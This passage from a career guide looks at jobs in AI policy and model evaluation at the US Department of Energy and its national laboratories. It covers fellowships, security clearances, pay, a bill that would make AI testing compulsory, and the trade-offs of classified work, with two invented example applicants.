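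Charles Yang's *2 years at DOE* gives an unusually frank account of this work. Yang was an engineer at an AI hardware start-up before he joined DOE to work on supply chains and critical minerals. When the new office opened, colleagues who knew about his technical background asked him to help. He did both jobs throughout 2024 without extra pay.

For the new office, Yang launched FASST, ran a seminar to teach DOE staff about AI and drafted a strategy for meeting data centres' demand for electricity. He also wrote a report on AI for energy that Biden's order called for. He doesn't mention any work on testing models. A policy adviser who wants to work on AI risk might easily spend most of their time on electricity supply.

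A lot of the work was getting other people to agree. Yang thinks a government report is often valuable less for its contents than for making a whole agency think about a question and settle on an answer. Every office involved has to sign off before publication. Young political appointees known as special assistants can speed this up, because they know their counterparts in the other offices.

Procedure was slow. Yang once wanted to collect companies' comments through an online form instead of by email. A law meant to reduce paperwork requires White House review of new government forms, and DOE's lawyers took nine months to make sure that his form would not need that review. He also tried to avoid a six-month competition for a data contract, but the shortcuts took almost a year.

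After nearly two years, he was earning less than in his first job out of college, even before adjusting for inflation. He blames personnel staff for not letting managers offer more within the federal pay scale. He also says federal employees are not allowed to write publicly about their work.

Job security was worse than many people expect of the civil service. The administration had dismissed DOE's federal employees on probation in the week before Yang wrote, apparently in February 2025. Probation covered new recruits and people who had been promoted or had moved from a contractor job to a federal one within the past year. Yang says the best people he had worked with were among those dismissed. A laboratory scientist who moves to headquarters could also be on probation for the first year.

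Yang nonetheless recommends the move and says his time at DOE confirmed his belief that technical people can make a difference there. His best evidence is from his work on minerals. Tax officials adopted a position he had helped to set out and roughly doubled the value of a tax credit for companies that process minerals. His largest AI project, FASST, ended when the administration that proposed it left office.

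### Where AI policy sits now

In a reorganisation on 20 November 2025, DOE renamed the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps and created a separate Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, according to McKenzie (2025), in *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization*. Both offices report to Gil. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes the AI and quantum office's job as leading and coordinating DOE's work on AI and supercomputers, so it has probably taken over much of what Fu's office did on AI.

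The 2027 budget request assigns the AI and quantum office to coordinate Genesis across the department, but as of April 2026, two senior people in the Office of Science were leading key parts of the mission. Three offices under Gil are therefore worth considering for an applicant interested in AI policy: the AI and quantum office, the renamed strategy office and the Office of Science.

It is hard to say how many jobs there are. Zhang (2025) reports in *House Science Committee Questions DOE Science Chief About Agency Reorganization* that, at a hearing in December 2025, Representative Bill Foster asked for past and projected staff numbers for every office on the new chart, to make sure that each had real capacity. Gil told the committee that the AI and quantum office would focus on helping companies deliver working quantum computers, so it seems unlikely to work on AI risk policy. NNSA, which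 the reorganisation left largely unchanged, is a better place to look for that work.

### A bill to make testing compulsory

Congress could change this by giving DOE a legal duty to test AI models. On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). The bill would require DOE to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment.

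The bill mainly covers systems whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to Modern Action, a site that explains legislation. Their developers would have to take part and, on request, give DOE the systems' code, training data and weights, along with details of their design and training. Congress Docket, another bill-summary site, adds that nobody could deploy a covered system commercially without complying, and that violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

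At the minimum rate, a year of violations would cost $365 million, which the largest technology companies could afford. The ban on deployment would probably worry them more. These rules are far stricter than Executive Order 14409, which relies on companies to volunteer.

DOE would test the systems, partly in classified settings, to estimate how likely dangerous incidents are, and would recommend to Congress each year how to oversee advanced AI. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill doesn't let DOE regulate developers directly, but argues that mandatory disclosure backed by fines is still regulation and would soon lead to more of it.

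The bill has not become law and probably won't in its present form. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) showed no further action as of June 2026. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the two senators pressed their leaders in September 2026 for a vote on "their AI bill", though this may have been a different one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published the same day, found no consensus on AI rules and a president still opposed to regulation. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, as the Department of Energy AI Act did, and will have to be reintroduced.

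Summaries of the bill give no staff numbers, but the duties it sets out suggest who DOE would need if a later version passed. It would need evaluators, many of them with clearances, and would probably find them at the laboratories that already do this testing. It would also need engineers to run models directly from their weights and security staff to protect those weights. Civil servants at headquarters would decide which systems the law covered and pursue companies that didn't comply. Policy analysts would write the yearly recommendations.

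These might not all be new jobs, however. The bill provides no new funding, and 90 days is very little time to recruit people and get them cleared. DOE would probably start by reassigning existing staff, which would favour people already working at a laboratory when the law passed.

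## Getting hired, getting cleared and deciding whether to go

For most people who want to test AI models at DOE, the way in is an ordinary laboratory job, either a staff post or a postdoc (a temporary post for recent PhD graduates). Few adverts mention model evaluation, so it helps to find a group that does it first. *Strategies for seeking a job at a national lab*, a set of slides in DOE's online archive, recommends a targeted search and writing directly to individual researchers. For example, someone interested in attacks on AI models could write to the people at Oak Ridge who built Photon without waiting for a vacancy. A postdoc can become a permanent job, as it did for Kailkhura at Livermore.

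Getting a federal job at headquarters takes more patience. *The US AI policy landscape*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers, describes agency hiring as slow and opaque. Applicants may wait months to hear anything, and 80,000 Hours recommends fellowships as a way around many of the usual hurdles.

### Programmes and fellowships

| Programme | Who can apply | Length and pay | Latest deadline | Main work |
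|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathways internships | Students enrolled at least part-time | Paid, length varies | Varies by vacancy | Depends on the office |
| Pathways Recent Graduates | People who graduated in the past two years | One year, paid | Varies by vacancy | Depends on the office |
| DOE Scholars | Students and recent graduates | Short placement with a stipend | Varies by year | An introduction to DOE |
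| Science, Technology and Policy Program | Postgraduates and faculty | Renewable at the office's discretion | Varies by listing | Mostly energy policy |
| NNSA Graduate Fellowship | Graduate students and recent graduates | One year, salaried | Usually autumn | Nuclear security policy and programme management |
| Horizon Fellowship | Usually a PhD or at least three years' work | One year, renewable, $130,000 | 30 August 2026 | AI and biotechnology policy |
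| AI for Science Fellowship | AI engineers, ideally from industry | About a year | 31 July 2026 | Genesis Mission projects |

According to the Department of Energy's *Internships & Fellowships*, people who complete a Pathways programme may move into a term or permanent federal job without competing again. The same page says that programmes run by the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE) don't lead directly to federal employment, and that participants are not federal employees. DOE Scholars and the Science, Technology and Policy Program are both ORISE programmes.

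ORISE's *What is the DOE Scholars Program?* lists AI and nuclear security among the program's fields, so a student could use it to get a first look at the relevant offices. The Science, Technology and Policy Program used to be more useful for AI than it is now. In 2024 it advertised for a fellow in the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, where Yang worked on FASST. A 2025 listing was for the Office of Policy, which mainly analyses domestic energy policy. The version on Academic Keys, a job site, required US citizenship.

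The NNSA Graduate Fellowship, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory manages, places people in NNSA's own offices and is open only to US citizens. It is the closest of the seven to nuclear risk policy, though a fellow could easily spend the year on warhead budgets or reactor fuel.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technical experts in government, runs the last two programmes in the table. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* gives the terms for its main fellowship in 2027. Senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years' experience, earn $190,000 or more. Junior fellows get a base salary of $78,000 for a six-month term and can only go to think tanks, so a recent graduate can't use the junior level to work at DOE. An earlier notice, PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, lists DOE's Office of Critical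 and Emerging Technologies among past placements. The 2027 notice doesn't mention DOE in its examples, so applicants should ask whether any DOE office still takes fellows.

Horizon and three partners set up the AI for Science Fellowship, new in 2026, to bring people who have trained or developed AI models in the private sector to the national laboratories. Fellows will build models for scientists, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they will test models for danger.

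### How to get a clearance

An employer has to sponsor a clearance application and show that the job requires a clearance, so people can't apply on their own. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an Office of Science laboratory in California, won't request a clearance "in anticipation of unspecified classified work" or to build a pool of cleared staff, according to its *Security Clearances* policy (2025).

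Department of Energy (DOE) rules forbid contractors to make a security clearance a condition of applying, so the department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* tells people without one to apply anyway.

According to the same page, an L clearance is roughly equivalent to a Secret clearance at other agencies, and a Q to a Top Secret. The match isn't exact because DOE's clearances also cover Restricted Data, the legal category for "born secret" information about nuclear weapons. Even the Secret part of that category requires a Q, so anyone who judges a model's answers about weapon design will almost certainly need one.

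Once the laboratory agrees to sponsor an applicant, the applicant fills in a long questionnaire about their life and gives fingerprints. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then usually investigates. It checks records and may interview the applicant and their family, friends, neighbours and colleagues. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE Clearance Topics of Interest* advises applicants to answer investigators' calls and texts promptly, and not to mistake them for spam. DOE makes the final decision, and applicants can follow their case on a website.

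Only US citizens are eligible. Dual citizens can apply if one of their nationalities is American, but some special programmes have stricter rules.

No single problem automatically disqualifies a person from getting a clearance, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises the law. It lists the most common reasons for refusal as close contacts in countries such as China and Russia, serious debts or unpaid taxes, drug use, and past mishandling of classified information. Some applicants don't realise that cannabis remains illegal under federal law even in states that allow it. If DOE proposes to refuse a clearance, the applicant has a right to see the information behind the proposal and respond to it.

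### How long it takes

DOE's current waiting times are hard to establish, but government-wide figures are available. Between April and June 2026, the investigation took an average of 82 days for Top Secret-level cases and 57 for Secret-level ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The whole process takes longer. From January to March, it averaged 148 days at the higher level and 85 at the lower, and those averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases.

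Defence industry contractors have waited longer than that. In the last quarter of 2025, Top Secret clearances took 227 days and Secret clearances took 156, again without the slowest tenth, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Laboratory staff are contractors too, but DOE decides their cases itself. In early 2022, it took an average of 105 days to process new Top Secret-level cases, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Secret Clearance Processing Times Hit Lowest Number This Year* (2022).

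All these numbers are somewhat uncertain. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found "significant data reliability issues" in clearance data. DCSA's backlog also grew from about 101,000 cases to 121,000 in the spring of 2026. Someone applying for a Q post would be sensible to plan for five to eight months beyond the time it takes to get a job offer.

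About 80% of people going through vetting start work before the decision, according to the council's *Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data and the figure includes many jobs far less sensitive than weapons work. New staff still need a clearance to see classified information. Without one, a new evaluator might write test software, run unclassified evaluations or study published attacks on models. In urgent cases a laboratory can ask for a temporary clearance, but applicants can't count on getting one.

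### Keeping a clearance and moving with it

According to Berkeley's policy, clearance holders take random drug tests, allow checks on their finances, report all foreign travel (including holidays) and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Automated checks of government and commercial records continue for as long as they hold the clearance. These checks have largely replaced the full reinvestigation that cleared staff used to go through every few years, and DCSA stopped offering most reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. Some laboratory web pages still describe the old system.

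Clearances transfer fairly well between DOE and other agencies. DOE will grant a Q clearance, without restarting the process, to someone who has a current Top Secret clearance and was investigated in the past five years. Other agencies should accept a Q as equal to Top Secret. Some intelligence work has extra conditions, such as passing a polygraph or, in some cases, having no foreign-born relatives.

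The clearance ends when the holder no longer needs it, for instance after leaving the job, but a later employer can ask for it to be reinstated. This makes a year or two at a weapons laboratory more valuable to someone who wants to move to another national security agency than to someone who plans to join a university.

### Work without a clearance

Berkeley does not allow classified information on its site, and it has staff and visitors from around the world. Only a few employees hold clearances, for work they do elsewhere. Much of the research at the other Office of Science laboratories is also open. Oak Ridge's security centre publishes some of its work on attacks, and a non-citizen could reasonably ask about joining its open projects. DOE still has to approve foreign nationals' access to its laboratories, and citizens of some countries face much tighter limits.

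Federal jobs at headquarters are mostly closed to non-citizens. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* suggests think tanks as an alternative and says some jobs in Congress are open to green card holders.

### Pay

Laboratories pay less than AI companies, often much less. The American Physical Society's *Career Profile* gives starting salaries for physicists at government-funded laboratories of $65,000 to $115,000 for postdoctoral researchers and $85,000 to $130,000 for staff scientists. An experienced AI engineer could probably ask for more. Leading AI companies have advertised research engineering jobs at over $300,000 a year, not including shares. Even the senior management post that Livermore advertised in early 2026 had a top advertised salary below $300,000.

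The Federation of American Scientists interviewed current and former staff of seven national laboratories, as well as laboratory operators, recruiters, science advocates and others, for a memo on the laboratories' workforce. Interviewees said the laboratories struggle to match industry salaries, and that expensive housing or remote sites deter some people. Many thought the chance to do work available nowhere else could make up for some of this. The staff interviewed had chosen to work at a laboratory, so that chance may appeal to them more than to most people.

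### The case for going

An evaluator with a Q clearance can see evidence that almost nobody outside government will see. If a frontier model could give real help to a bomb-maker, cleared staff would be among the first to know and could tell officials with the power to act.

The laboratories also seem to be short of people who know AI well. In Horizon Institute for Public Service's *The “AI for Science” opportunity*, Yang recalls that when he was at DOE, laboratory directors said their main constraint was a lack of skilled AI people with industry experience, ahead of computing power, data or money. An engineer who would be one of hundreds at an AI company might therefore make more difference at a laboratory.

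Yang was promoting the AI for Science Fellowship in that interview, and now works at Renaissance Philanthropy, which helped create it. But DOE has acted as though the shortage is real. Its *Genesis Mission RFI Analysis* (2026) covers its public request for ideas on training people in both AI and a science, and on preparing doctoral students for such careers. Neither source shows that the laboratories lack people to test models for danger. The directors may mostly have wanted engineers to build scientific models.

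### The case against

A researcher who spends three years on classified tests may have little to show a future employer, and can't warn the public about an alarming result. The duty to protect secrets continues after the clearance ends, and disclosing them can bring criminal penalties. Someone who wants to publish can look for open research at Oak Ridge or Livermore, or try to split their time between open and classified projects. Those options don't help much with AI evaluations on nuclear topics, where even the test questions may be secret. DOE and its labs are probably a poor fit for people who believe that public pressure is the best way to make AI safer.

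If an application takes four months and a Q clearance takes six more, a new evaluator may not see a classified result for most of a year, by which time AI companies will have released new models. 80,000 Hours advises people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years to choose jobs that focus on AI early. Evaluators lose less time if they can do unclassified work while they wait or already hold a current Top Secret clearance, which makes this route much more attractive to people leaving the armed forces or an intelligence agency.

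Federal jobs have also become less secure. In February 2025 the administration dismissed more than 300 NNSA employees, according to press reports, then took most of them back within days. DOE said it had dismissed fewer than 50. Thousands of staff across the department later accepted offers to resign, and NNSA sent about 1,400 people home without pay during the government shutdown that October. These cuts fell on federal employees, and the dismissals did not extend to contractor staff at the laboratories, though their budgets still depend on Congress and the White House. Bracken reported in *Nuclear weapons risk analysis, procurement and more* (2025) that AI work at some laboratories was continuing "unabated" despite billions of dollars in proposed cuts. The report relied on two IT leaders at the laboratories, who had little incentive to describe disruption.

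A new hire may end up on a project they didn't want. Most AI money at DOE goes to science and weapons, and a group that loses its evaluation funding may move its staff to projects that are still funded. An applicant can ask who pays for the post, how long the funding lasts and whether staff have turned down projects before, though even an honest answer may no longer hold a year later. Someone who could not accept any nuclear weapons work shouldn't join a weapons laboratory in the hope of avoiding it. An Office of Science laboratory would be a better choice, although an engineer there could still spend years making AI more capable.

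80,000 Hours warns that people in government can do harm by giving the impression that someone is managing the risks of AI when nobody is. Secret testing seems especially likely to give that impression, because a company can mention that NNSA has tested its model, and the public will never learn whether the tests were any good. The best reason to take such a job anyway may be that weak tests are more likely to improve if some of the people running them care about the result. That depends on whether managers listen and whether the evaluator would be willing to resign if they didn't.

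### How far to trust the published advice

80,000 Hours lists DOE among the departments most relevant to AI policy, mainly because its laboratories have large supercomputers. It warns that work at the Defense Department has significant potential for harm but gives no such warning about DOE, which is odd because DOE is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads.

80,000 Hours generally doesn't recommend a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior one takes so long. This is a good reason to be wary of a junior post at headquarters, but it matters less at the laboratories, where a new scientist can run an evaluation without being senior to anyone. 80,000 Hours also speaks well of contractor-run research centres, which people often join between government jobs, and most of DOE's laboratories are centres of this kind.

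The Horizon Institute for Public Service has free guides to DOE and to the national laboratories. The DOE guide covers the department's structure, its AI and biosecurity offices and how to find work there. *US Federal Agency Profiles*, an audio version, dates the text to 16 January 2025, four days before the change of administration and ten months before the Genesis Mission. Its description of DOE's structure should still be useful, but readers should check that every office and programme it names is current.

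### Two invented applicants

Ruth is a 32-year-old US citizen and machine-learning engineer. She has spent six years training language models at a private company, where she earns $280,000, and she wants to find out what harm people could do with frontier models.

She is a strong candidate for the AI for Science Fellowship, but it would probably put her on a Genesis project. Even if a second round opens and she persuades a laboratory to let her work on evaluations, waiting for a Q clearance could take up half the year. A staff job suits her better. She should write now to the security researchers at Oak Ridge and the safety group at Livermore, and ask each how much of the work is open and who would pay her salary. If she used cannabis last summer, she should stop before applying and tell the truth on the form.

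Her pay could fall by half. If she can't accept that cut, or if neither group needs an engineer, she could look for a job building safeguards at an AI company. People at Anthropic did this kind of work when they used NNSA's indicators to build a classifier. She would have less access to classified information there, but she could start within weeks.

Owen is 25 and finished a master's in public policy in May 2026, with a thesis on arms control. He is a US citizen, has worked for one year and can't write much code. At that stage, Horizon would treat him as a junior fellow and place him at a think tank. DOE Scholars would give him experience but no job at the end.

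The NNSA Graduate Fellowship fits him best, because it would put him in the agency that leads on nuclear risks from AI and give him a sponsor for a clearance. If he has missed the autumn deadline, he should check that he will still count as a recent graduate at the next one. Meanwhile, he can apply for Recent Graduates posts on USAJOBS, for which he qualifies until May 2028. He should ask each office what its last graduate worked on, because the work may well be on electricity, as Yang's two years at headquarters suggest.
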